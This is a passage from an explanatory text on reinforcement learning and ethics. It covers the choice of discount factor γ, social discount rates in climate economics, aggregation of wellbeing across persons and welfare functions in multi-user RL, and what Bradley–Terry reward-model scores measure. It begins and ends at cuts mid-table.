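| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 7.1 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 22.4 | 4,603 |

Sometimes γ describes the task itself. If every step brings a 1% chance that a power cut ends the run, the agent has a 37% chance of still running 100 steps later, and the expected undiscounted total reward equals the discounted total with γ = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting "inherent" when it reflects a property of the task such as this, and "artificial" when it serves only the algorithm. They warn that a constant γ misdescribes the risk when the risk depends on what the agent does, as when a robot can drive down a staircase. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles such cases by multiplying γ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation and the action, and proves that value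 updates still converge.

### Tuning γ

Many researchers choose γ the way they choose a step size, by trying several values and keeping the one that works. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) compared 0.995, 0.999 and 1 on a benchmark with 256 goals. The first two led to similar success rates late in training, and 1 did substantially worse. *Learning to Explore* (2026) tried values from 0.5 to 1.0 for language-model agents. Agents took more steps at higher values and gathered much redundant information at the highest, so the researchers settled on 0.9. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lowering γ generally makes training with neural networks more stable, even when the objective includes no discounting.

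The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) instead treats γ as part of the objective. Whether this description fits a project depends on how the project measures success. Researchers who train with γ = 0.999 and then compare undiscounted success rates are using γ as a training tool.

The discount factor γ is usually 1 for language models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained models on mathematics and reasoning problems and found that γ = 1 worked best, although they note that it is usually considered a poor choice elsewhere in reinforcement learning. Every answer ends, so the return is finite without discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks use γ = 1, and points out that a lower value would favour short answers because the reward usually arrives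 with the last token. With γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 would be discounted to about 0.82 for a correct answer of 200 tokens and about 0.37 for one of 1,000 tokens.

The same thing happens in any task where success ends the episode. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that discounting then favours early success over success that is more likely but comes later. With γ = 0.99, a 50% chance of succeeding at step 10 is worth 0.45, while a 90% chance of succeeding at step 100 is worth 0.33. To keep the discounted value within one percentage point of the success probability in episodes of up to 100 steps, γ has to be at least 0.9999.

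### Tasks that never end

Setting γ to 1 does not work for a cooling system that runs indefinitely. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting does not define a goal for such tasks, at least when the environment is too big for the agent to represent every possible policy.

A policy is optimal under the standard definition if it has the highest discounted value in every situation. A small environment always has such a policy, but a neural network that covers far more situations than it can treat separately usually cannot represent it and has to compromise. If one compromise does better on hot days and another does better on cold days, neither ranks above the other under the standard definition.

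A designer could rank them by averaging over situations, but then she needs weights. If she weights situations by how likely the agent is to start in them, the first few days of an endless task get far too much importance. If she weights them by how often each policy visits them, γ drops out. In the long run a policy earns some average reward r̄ per step, so its weighted discounted value is

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄ / (1 − γ),

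and changing γ multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. Naik and colleagues conclude that she should maximise the average reward directly.

Common algorithms don't do this, because they pick whichever action has the highest discounted value in the present situation. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent chooses again and again between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after five steps. Waiting earns twice as much in the long run. An agent with γ = 0.8 takes the 1, while an agent with γ = 0.9 waits. A γ close enough to 1 always gives the right policy, but the threshold depends on facts about the environment that the designer doesn't know, and most algorithms get less stable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) discusses the objection and also recommends average reward for continuing tasks.

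I think the objection succeeds against discounting as a definition of the goal, but average reward has a gap of its own.

Dewanto and Gallagher note that the long-run average reward ignores whatever happens for only a limited time. A cooling system that overheats the servers for a year and then works perfectly has the same long-run average as one that works perfectly from the start.

### Discounts that vary by situation

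Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a rational agent needs a constant γ at all. He imagines someone who walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and who can jump down one level at a time but never climb back up. Suppose the options have these utilities:

| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 |
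| Stay on the middle path | 0 |
| From the middle path, jump down now | 80 |
| From the middle path, walk one step, then jump down | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down twice in a row | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

Nothing here looks irrational, but no constant γ fits. A step on the middle path followed by an option worth 80 has to be worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. Likewise, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. Staying on a path forever is worth its reward divided by 1 − γ, and

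(70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ) − (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ) = 10.

The middle path therefore comes out 10 better than the high path whatever γ is, although it should be 50 worse.

Pitis adds three axioms to the four utility axioms: actions that can never come up make no difference, plans made before a step agree with preferences after it, and what happens in the very distant future matters less and less. From these seven axioms he derives the same kind of formula as Bowling and his co-authors, a step's reward plus a discount times the expected utility of what follows. His discount, Γ, depends on the situation and the action. The supplement to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* fits the cliff example with a discount of 0.5 for a step on the high path, 0.875 for a step on the middle path and 0.9 for everything else. Γ can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the future is still discounted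 in the long run, whereas the axiom of temporal γ-indifference keeps the discount at 1 or below.

Pitis proves that for any constant γ below 1, there is a reward function under which the best policy is still the right one and has the correct value, but worse policies may be ranked in the wrong order. This matters because real agents rarely find the best policy. The size of γ is also hard to judge by intuition, since raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of an endless reward of 1 per step from 100 to 111.

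### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually treat a discount factor as a fact about a person's preferences, which they estimate from her choices, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, observes. Governments face a further question when they decide on a sea wall or a climate policy, which is how much weight they ought to give to benefits that come decades later. The standard answer is the Ramsey rule:

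r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the yearly rate for discounting future consumption, meaning goods and services measured in money. Pure time preference, δ, is the rate for discounting wellbeing only because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. If η is 1 and people consume 2% more next year, an extra euro will do them about 2% less good. If their wellbeing also counts for 1.5% less, a project that costs one euro today must return about €1.035 next year to be worthwhile. The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the rule's simplifications in a survey of the debate. In its basic form, for instance, the rule treats everyone alive in a given year as equally rich.

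The best-known disagreement is about climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the UK government used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, so r was 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who chose his parameters to match observed market returns, used δ = 1.5%, η = 2 and g of roughly 2%, so r was about 5.5%. Preventing €1 million of damage a century from now is worth about €249,000 today at Stern's rate and about €4,700 at Nordhaus's. Of the 4.1 percentage point difference, 1.4 points come from δ, and the rest comes from how rich they expect later people to be and how much less they think an extra euro helps richer people. Someone who gives present and future wellbeing equal weight could therefore still discount money at 4%, using Nordhaus's η and g.

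Stern included his 0.1% annual rate for the chance that humanity goes extinct, not for impatience. At that rate, the chance of extinction is about 10% over a century, but wellbeing in a hundred years counts fully if anyone is there to have it. HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* likewise separates pure time preference (δ) from the rest of the rate used to discount wellbeing. In 2020 the UK government set δ at 0.5%, which Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) traces to the median answer in a survey of experts. The government added 1% for catastrophic risks and 2% for growth, for a total of 3.5%. For health benefits it left out the growth term and used 1.5%, on the assumption that a healthy year does people as much good when they are richer.

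### The case for zero

At δ = 1.5% a year, one death today counts as much as about 1,700 deaths in 500 years. Frank Ramsey, who published the mathematics behind the rule in 1928, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Henry Sidgwick had argued in the nineteenth century that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives cannot affect the value of her happiness. Derek Parfit compared distance in time to distance in space. If someone shoots an arrow into a wood and wounds a stranger, he cannot excuse himself by saying that the stranger was far away, and Parfit thought that "far in the future" was no better an excuse.

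Parfit also explained why discounting can look reasonable. Distant effects are often less certain, and later people may be richer, but these reasons don't always get stronger with time, and they never do so at one fixed rate. He wanted policymakers to count each reason directly. Broome adds that economists can be right to discount future goods even if it is wrong to discount future wellbeing, which removes much of the apparent conflict between economists and philosophers.

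### The case against zero

Many economists object that setting δ = 0 would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. In a simple growth model where capital always earns the same return i, the best share of income to save is (i − δ)/(ηi). If δ = 0, that share is half when η = 2 and two-thirds when η = 1.5. With δ = 1.5%, η = 2 and a return of 5%, it falls to 35%. Kenneth Arrow took this kind of result as a reason to let each generation favour itself.

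Parfit replied that if such sacrifices are too great, it is because nobody has a duty to give up so much, regardless of when others would benefit. I find his point about timing convincing.

A positive δ also reduces the weight of harms to later people that could be prevented with almost no sacrifice, and the worry about sacrifice doesn't apply to those harms.

A more technical objection involves a future that never ends. Suppose stream A gives successive generations a wellbeing of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, and stream B is the same except that the second generation also gets 1. Both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so reordering the generations in A produces B. Someone who holds that order never matters must therefore call the two equally good, even though B is better for one generation and worse for none.

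Equal treatment might require only that swapping finitely many generations makes no difference. In 1965 Peter Diamond showed that even this is incompatible with two other plausible requirements: that making one generation better off and none worse off always improves the outcome, and that the ranking is continuous, so that tiny changes in wellbeing never cause a sudden jump. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no numerical score can satisfy both the swapping and improvement requirements, even without continuity. Rankings without scores can satisfy both, but no one can construct such a ranking explicitly. The long-run average treats generations equally but is unchanged by the improvement in B, just as it was unchanged by the year of overheated servers.

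In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans studied continuous scores that respond to what happens in the first period and give the same rankings when everything happens one period later. He proved that any such score must favour earlier wellbeing in at least some cases.

These theorems show that equal treatment has drawbacks if the future is infinite. They are no reason to think that a later person's pain is less bad, or to choose a discount rate of 1.5% over one of 0.0001%. The risk of extinction may also remove the problem. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and the expected total of wellbeing is finite without any pure time preference. But if the risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, humanity would have about an 82% chance of lasting forever, and the expected total could be infinite again.

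Experts disagree about δ. Drupp et al. (2015) asked 197 academics who had published on discounting about each part of the Ramsey rule. The most common answer for δ was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney concludes that over the long periods involved in climate change, a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for either the ethical reasons for δ or the economic reasons based on growth.

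### When γ expresses a moral view

The values of γ common in training would imply extreme values of δ. If one step is a day, γ = 0.99 gives a reward one year away a weight of 0.026. To match a δ of 1.5% a year, the daily γ would have to be 0.99996.

| Discounting | Weight after one year | Weight after a century |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 per day | 0.026 | less than 10⁻¹⁵⁹ |
| δ = 1.5% per year | 0.985 | 0.23 |
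| δ = 0.1% per year | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| δ = 0 | 1 | 1 |

A developer can use γ = 0.99 and still care about next year. In Ana's app, γ discounts minutes of viewing, which are not her wellbeing. Even where the reward does measure wellbeing, γ may be used only to help training. Suppose a hospital trains a scheduling system, and the reward is the number of healthy days its patients gain. If the staff use γ = 0.99 because training was unstable at 1, but compare the finished schedules by total healthy days, they have taken no view on whether later days matter less. If they would keep 0.99 even when training worked just as well without it, and judge the schedules by the discounted total, they are counting a patient's healthy day next year as 2.6% of one today. That means they think later days matter less, except to the extent that γ reflects a real chance that those days never come.

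A γ chosen for stability can still hurt patients whose treatment takes a long time to help them. The staff would have to check the trained schedule against the undiscounted total to see whether it does.

### Should ethics discount an agent's rewards?

Brian Tomasik thinks that even simple reinforcement learning agents may matter morally to a very small degree. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, he asks whether an outside observer should discount an agent's later rewards because the agent does, assuming those rewards are good for it.

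Tomasik rejects discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later, since an experience counts the same whenever it happens. But the agent would give up a larger reward later for a smaller one now, and he thinks its later self would agree with that choice. Treating all its rewards equally therefore means overriding its preference. He suggests that the agent may discount only because its future is uncertain. In that case, an observer who has read the code and expects the agent to keep running could ignore the discount, although the laptop running the agent could still crash.

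This works best when γ reflects the chance that the task ends. If a developer chose 0.99 because 1 made training unstable, the agent's trade-offs result from that choice, not from uncertainty about its future. It is also unclear whether the agent's later self would agree with the earlier trade. A discounted return includes only future rewards, so by the time the larger reward would have arrived, it can't be used to compare that trade with the alternative.

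## Adding over time and adding over persons

A return adds up one agent's rewards over time, and utilitarians add up wellbeing over persons. Leaving discounting aside, the two formulas look the same:

return = r₁ + r₂ + … (one number per step)
social welfare = w₁ + w₂ + … (one number per person)

The lower formula is a social welfare function, a rule that combines the wellbeing of several persons into one ranking of outcomes. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the best-known drawback of using a sum with two users, here called Ana and her friend Ben. Policy A gives Ana 10 and Ben 0. Policy B gives each of them 4. The sum ranks A higher, by 10 to 8.

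Other welfare functions rank B higher. Nash welfare is the nth root of the product of the n numbers, which is √(10 × 0) = 0 for A and √(4 × 4) = 4 for B. The maximin rule ranks outcomes by the worst-off person's number, which is also 0 for A and 4 for B.

Now suppose that both numbers belong to Ana, who can have either 10 today and 0 tomorrow or 4 on each day. The uneven option still has the higher sum, but most of what seemed wrong with it is gone. The same person has both the good day and the bad one, so the option isn't unfair to anyone. Ana might still want to spread her pleasures out because she tires of them or likes having something to look forward to. But as Parfit (1973) points out, these are reasons to expect a higher total from spreading them out, so correct numbers would already reflect them. She could also object if the app made the choice without asking her, but that objection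 is about who decides and would apply to the even option too.

### Rawls and Nozick

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argues that utilitarianism looks natural because it extends one person's reasoning to a whole society. A person may accept a loss now for a larger gain later, so it seems that a society may accept losses for some of its members in return for larger gains for others. To extend the reasoning this way, utilitarians have imagined an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and merges them into one system. Rawls objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He thinks a society consists of distinct people with separate aims, and that the right principles for it are those they would agree to from a fair starting point.

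In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) notes that people put up with the dentist's drill to avoid worse pain later. He argues that a society can't make the same trade, because there are only individual people and no social entity that both suffers the harm and enjoys the benefit. Someone who is sacrificed for others gets nothing that makes up for it.

Neither objection applies when Ana has 10 today and 0 tomorrow. But with two users, the objections don't both support policy B. If Ana already has 10, moving to B takes 6 from her so that Ben can have 4, and Nozick would object to forcing that on her too. He objects to imposing losses on some people for the sake of others, so replacing the sum with another welfare function doesn't answer his objection.

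### What utilitarians reply

*The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) collects the main replies. R. M. Hare held that equal concern for separate people just means giving equal weight to everyone's interests. Utilitarians also agree that Ben's gain does not compensate Ana, but they deny that only compensation could justify her loss. Anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need accepts some uncompensated losses. This is a good reply to someone who rejects all such losses, but Rawls accepts some, so he and utilitarians disagree about which losses are justified and why.

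A related worry is that the sum treats people as interchangeable containers of wellbeing. Chappell and Meissner imagine someone with enough antivenom for only one of two poisoned people, who feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. They think her indifference is a moral mistake, but that utilitarianism doesn't require it. She can value each person separately and feel torn between them, just as an art lover might burn one painting to save five and still regret losing it.

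The hardest cases involve many small benefits. T. M. Scanlon imagined a man, Jones, trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where he will be in severe pain for an hour unless the station interrupts a football match. Most people think the station should interrupt the match no matter how many people are watching. Adding up wellbeing across people implies that, with enough viewers, the match should go on.

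Parfit answered by testing a principle that many people find plausible: one extra year of life for one person is better than one extra minute for any number of others. Suppose someone faces this choice once for each member of a community of just over a million people, and always follows the principle. Everyone gains a year. If he had always chosen the minutes, everyone would have gained about a million minutes, or roughly two years. So at least when the choice is repeated, refusing to add small benefits can leave everyone worse off.

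Maximin has worse problems. Taken literally, it implies that we should give a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth rather than prevent a nuclear war that would leave that person unharmed. Prioritarianism is a milder alternative that adds up benefits but gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. This would explain why Jones matters more than a great many viewers, though not why he matters more than any number of them. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* argues that prioritarianism does not meet Rawls's objection, because it fails to take the distinction between persons seriously in much the same way as utilitarianism.

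### Parfit on personal identity

Parfit also questioned how deep the distinction between persons goes. On what he calls the Complex View, being the same person over time consists only of bodily continuity and psychological continuity, such as memories, intentions and character traits that carry over from year to year.

Parfit considers a child who must undergo some hardship, either for his own greater benefit as an adult or for a similar benefit to someone else. Most people think it matters who benefits, because the hardship is at least not unfair if the child himself does. On the Complex View, this matters less if the adult shares few memories or aims with the child.

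This could lead people to demand fairness between the child and his adult self, as they now do between different people. Or it could lead them to give fairness less weight everywhere, because the boundaries between people are less important than they seemed. Parfit thinks the case for giving it less weight is stronger. He accepts that a benefit to a stranger can't compensate the child for a burden, since compensation has to go to the same person. But a benefit can outweigh a burden without compensating for it, whoever receives the benefit.

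Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, accepts Parfit's account of identity but denies that it has this consequence for morality. Close psychological connections fade over the years, but a chain of overlapping connections still links the whole life. Someone who learns that she will develop Alzheimer's disease and then be tortured has reason to be as horrified by the torture as she would be if she were going to stay healthy, even though the later patient will have few of her memories. If that is right, whole lives remain the natural units for questions of fairness.

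Parfit's argument weakens the objection to the sum for those who accept both his view of identity and his judgement about fairness, but it doesn't show that the sum is correct. Someone could accept the Complex View and conclude that giving Ana 10 today and 0 in thirty years is unfair to the later Ana. According to *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010), philosophers have studied distribution over time far less than distribution between persons.

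### What each sum needs

Adding Ana's numbers for two days requires one scale that covers both days. The standard gamble can provide this scale if it includes prizes on both evenings. If she is indifferent between a film tonight and a film tomorrow, the two get the same number. Adding the numbers also requires further conditions, such as the fifth axiom that the reward hypothesis needs.

The standard gamble cannot put Ana and Ben on one scale, because doubling all of Ben's numbers, or adding 5 to them, represents his preferences equally well. But these changes can alter which policy is better:

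| Ben's numbers | Policy A (Ana, Ben) | Policy B (Ana, Ben) | Higher sum | Higher Nash welfare | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10, 0 | 4, 4 | A | B | B |
| Doubled | 10, 0 | 4, 8 | B | B | B |
| Increased by 5 | 10, 5 | 4, 9 | A | A | A |

The sum needs a common unit, but it doesn't matter where each person's zero lies. Nash welfare is the other way round. Doubling Ben's numbers multiplies the score of every policy by the same factor, whereas moving his zero can reverse the ranking. The maximin rule has to compare how well off Ana and Ben are, so it needs both a common unit and a common zero. (Doubling makes no difference to it here only because twice 0 is still 0.)

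Many economists think that nobody can meaningfully make such comparisons. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Yew-Kwang Ng disagrees and points out that we need these comparisons to answer questions of equality and distribution. One common unit he considers is Francis Edgeworth's "just perceivable increment" of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. Using it assumes that such an increment is worth the same in everyone's life.

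### Harsanyi's theorem and the objection to it

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took adding for granted, whereas John Harsanyi argued for it. His aggregation theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the four utility axioms, that society's ranking of gambles satisfies them too, and that society is indifferent whenever every person is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. For example, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives the two users, Ana and Ben, an expected utility of 5 each, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain (5, 5), and society must be as well. By the axioms,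 the toss's value to society is also the average of the values of (10, 0) and (0, 10). If society treats the two people alike, those outcomes are equally good, so each must be as good as (5, 5), and only the total can matter. The theorem does not determine the weights, so treating people alike is a further assumption, and it still requires units of utility that are comparable between people.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that the theorem adds up the wrong quantity. Suppose the numbers 10, 0, 4 and 4 measure wellbeing, but Ana and Ben are both cautious, so the utility that represents their choices between gambles is the square root of their wellbeing. Total utility is then about 3.16 for policy A and 4 for policy B, although total wellbeing is still higher for A. A prioritarian could use the same square roots to give more weight to the worse off, so the theorem's formula doesn't have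 to express utilitarianism. Sen therefore called the result "primarily a representation theorem", as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) argues that utilitarians need numbers whose differences have a meaning, while on his and Sen's view von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory provides only an order.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "wellbeing" never had a precise scale of its own for utilities to mismatch, so he may use utilities to make the word precise. This is a good defence if there is no independent measure of wellbeing. But someone who counts just perceivable increments does have one, and for that person the square roots in the example describe a real mismatch between utility and wellbeing.

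### One reward for many users

Developers who train one system for many people usually pool everyone's rewards, which adds across persons even if they don't think of it that way. How they collect and process the data determines each person's weight in the sum. Suppose Ana opens the video app ten times a week and Ben opens it once. A change to the app would add 2 minutes to each of Ana's sessions and take 10 minutes from Ben's. If training counts every session equally, the change gains 20 − 10 = 10 minutes a week, so training pushes the app towards it. If the developers instead average each user's sessions before adding, the change scores 2 − 10 = −8, so training pushes the app away from it.

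Whoever chose to count sessions probably did so because the software stores data by session, not because Ana's interests matter ten times as much as Ben's. A user who switches off tracking has a weight of zero. Normalising rewards, as GRPO does, also affects how users are weighted against each other, because a small difference in reward for one user's question can then have as much influence as a large difference for another's.

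An app that can treat Ana and Ben separately has to choose between them only when its policy network is too limited to suit everyone or when users compete for something scarce. Fan and colleagues imagine a delivery company that trains a system to complete as many deliveries as possible. The total rises, but some districts get worse service than before because it is easier to make many deliveries where customers live close together. When the engineers increase the reward for those districts, service gets worse in others.

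Language models face the same trade-off when they hand out resources directly. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 models distribute tasks among recipients who would produce different returns on investment. Most models favoured total output over equality, and common persuasion tactics easily changed their allocations. The researchers call the models' default "utilitarian", but the models favoured total productivity, which may have little to do with how well the recipients' lives go.

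### A reward for each person

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a vector at each step, a list of rewards with one entry for each goal or, as Fan and colleagues use it, for each user. A welfare function then combines the returns into one score. If that function is a weighted sum, a single reward per step would work just as well. Nash welfare and maximin don't reduce to a single reward per step.

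With these functions, the designer also has to decide when to apply them. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two criteria. Writing **G** for the list of returns and W for the welfare function, they are

W(E[**G**]), the welfare of the expected returns, and
E[W(**G**)], the expected welfare.

Suppose one policy tosses a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben gets 1 while the other gets nothing, and a second policy always gives each of them 0.49. The coin toss gives each person an expected return of 0.5, so the Nash welfare of expected returns is 0.5, higher than the second policy's 0.49. But every toss leaves someone with nothing, so the expected Nash welfare of the coin toss is 0. Vamplew and colleagues recommend using expected welfare when the result of each episode matters, and the welfare of expected returns when only the average over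 many episodes does. For example, Ana and Ben might be happy to toss a coin every evening to decide who picks the film, but not to decide who gets a single dose of antivenom.

Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode. But if the numbers are utilities, Ana and Ben both prefer the toss to a certain 0.49, while expected Nash welfare ranks the certain 0.49 higher. The welfare of expected returns ranks the toss higher, as Ana and Ben do, but it violates the independence axiom because it ranks a toss between two equally good outcomes above either outcome. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum avoids both problems, and a weighted sum allows policy A.

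### Why a fair policy needs a memory

Suppose Ana has received 9 so far and Ben 1, and the agent can now give Ana 4 or Ben 2. Giving to Ana produces the larger sum, whatever each has already received. Nash welfare, the product of their totals, would be 13 × 1 = 13 if the agent gives to Ana and 9 × 3 = 27 if it gives to Ben, so giving to Ben is better by that measure. If Ana had received 1 and Ben 9, the products would be 5 × 9 = 45 and 1 × 11 = 11, and giving to Ana would be better. Under Nash welfare, the best action therefore depends on what each person has already received, even when the agent's options are the same.

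Fan and colleagues show how much Nash welfare a policy can lose by having no memory. In their example, one of n users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The agent then gives 1 to everyone except one user of its choice. If it leaves out the user who was already rewarded, everyone ends up with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. Otherwise, the user it leaves out ends up with nothing and Nash welfare is 0. An agent that remembers the first reward always chooses correctly, while one without memory does so with probability 1/n, so with 100 users its expected Nash welfare is 0.01.

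Vamplew and colleagues suggest adding the rewards received so far to the description of the situation. Adding information about the past also worked for the station display.

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, estimates each user's future return from each action. It adds these estimates to what each user has already received and picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a policy whose Nash welfare is arbitrarily close to the best possible, unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

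They tested the algorithm in two small grid worlds, averaging over 50 runs with 10,000 steps per episode. In one, a taxi carries one passenger at a time between several pairs of origins and destinations, and each pair has its own entry in the reward. They compared four methods:

| Method | How it chooses | Result in the taxi world |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare Q-Learning | Counts past and expected rewards | Highest Nash welfare, second-highest total |
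| The same estimates without memory | Counts only expected rewards | Lower on both measures than with memory |
| Best weighted sum | Maximises one fixed mix of the rewards | Highest total, lowest Nash welfare |
| Taking turns | Serves one pair for 227 steps, then the next | Nash welfare slightly below Welfare Q-Learning |

The weighted sum failed because the taxi kept serving the closest pairs, and no choice of weights made it serve all of them. Taking turns worked well with the taxi, but only after a search for the best interval. It did worse in the other world, where an agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear at random places, because the agent walks past gems next to it while it is concentrating on gold.

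The researchers also tested the effect of changing the units in that world. When each item was worth 10, the agent using the weighted sum largely ignored swords. When they raised the reward for swords to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems. The agent trained on Nash welfare collected a similar balance of all three in both cases, as one would expect from the table with Ben's doubled numbers. This stability is useful to a designer who doesn't know how to compare one user's units with another's.

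Nash welfare still depends on where zero lies on each user's scale. It is not defined when someone's total is negative, and every policy scores 0 if one user gets nothing no matter what the agent does. Fan and colleagues partly avoid this by adding a small constant to every total before taking logarithms, but the size of the constant then affects how much priority goes to a user with almost nothing. Learning also slowed as they added entries to the reward, and an app with millions of users would need millions of entries.

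## What a reward model's Bradley–Terry score measures

Adding rewards makes sense only if they share a unit. For a language model that learns from human comparisons, the unit comes from how often people pick one answer over another. Most developers turn those choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to rank competitors from match results.

### From choices to scores

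Suppose Ana asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, and a rater compares two possible answers, A and B. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a fixed score r, that the rater perceives this score with some random error, and that she picks the answer that seems better. She therefore picks A whenever the gap r(A) − r(B) exceeds the difference between her two errors. If that difference follows a standard logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, then

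P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The logistic curve depends on an assumption about how raters' errors are distributed. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that normally distributed errors would instead give Φ, the normal cumulative distribution function. Mazeika and colleagues used Φ to model language models' choices.

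For each comparison, the training loss is

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Suppose 95 of 100 raters pick A. With d for the gap, the total loss is −95 ln σ(d) − 5 ln σ(−d). Its slope is 100σ(d) − 95, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.95, which gives

d = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

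The fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds that raters pick A.

Real datasets rarely contain 100 votes on the same pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models averaged more than 26,000 comparisons each. In reward modelling, each answer usually appears in only one comparison. For a single comparison on its own, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no best gap. Reward models can still learn sensible gaps because one network scores all the answers and has to give similar pairs similar gaps. The 95% is then a rate across many similar pairs, such as pairs in which one answer has a spelling mistake.

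### What the comparisons leave open

Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. Suppose an answer to Ana's medicine question scores 3 and an answer to a question about soup scores 1. Lowering the scores of all answers to her question by 5 would fit the comparisons equally well and would put the soup answer ahead. The comparisons therefore don't show which of the two answers is better. For this reason, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

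A developer who wants the chatbot to stay silent unless it has a good answer can't simply require a score of at least 2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) identifies the lack of a trustworthy threshold as a main weakness of these scores, and proposes labeling some answers "good", "normal" or "bad". Sun and colleagues suggest having raters compare answers to different prompts, which would also help put the scores on a common scale. They expect these answers to differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt, which should make raters' choices more reliable. But raters would need some idea of what makes an answer about medicine better than an answer about soup.

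For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the unknown constant is harmless in training because subtracting a baseline removes it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that two reward functions rank all language models the same way if and only if one equals the other times a positive constant, which must be the same for all prompts, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. But for an agent that acts over many steps, an arbitrary bonus for being in one situation can change which policy is best.

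### Consistency is not importance

The gap between two answers' scores measures how consistently raters choose one over the other, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. If raters reject a spelling mistake in 95% of comparisons, the mistake lowers an answer's score by 2.94 points. If a dosage error is hard to notice and raters reject it in only 60% of comparisons, it lowers the score by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 points, about a seventh as much. Whitfill and Slocum make the same point with a dangerous medical error that raters do notice. Nearly all raters reject both that error and an obvious spelling mistake, so the two produce about the same gap.

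These gaps matter because training treats them as strengths. The usual objective for one prompt rewards a high average score and charges a price β for drifting from the reference policy π_ref:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

summed over possible answers y. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing. That requires r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer, so

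π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β).

Suppose a flaw appears in half of the reference policy's answers and nothing else distinguishes them. The formula gives the share of answers that still have the flaw after training:

| Flaw | Gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
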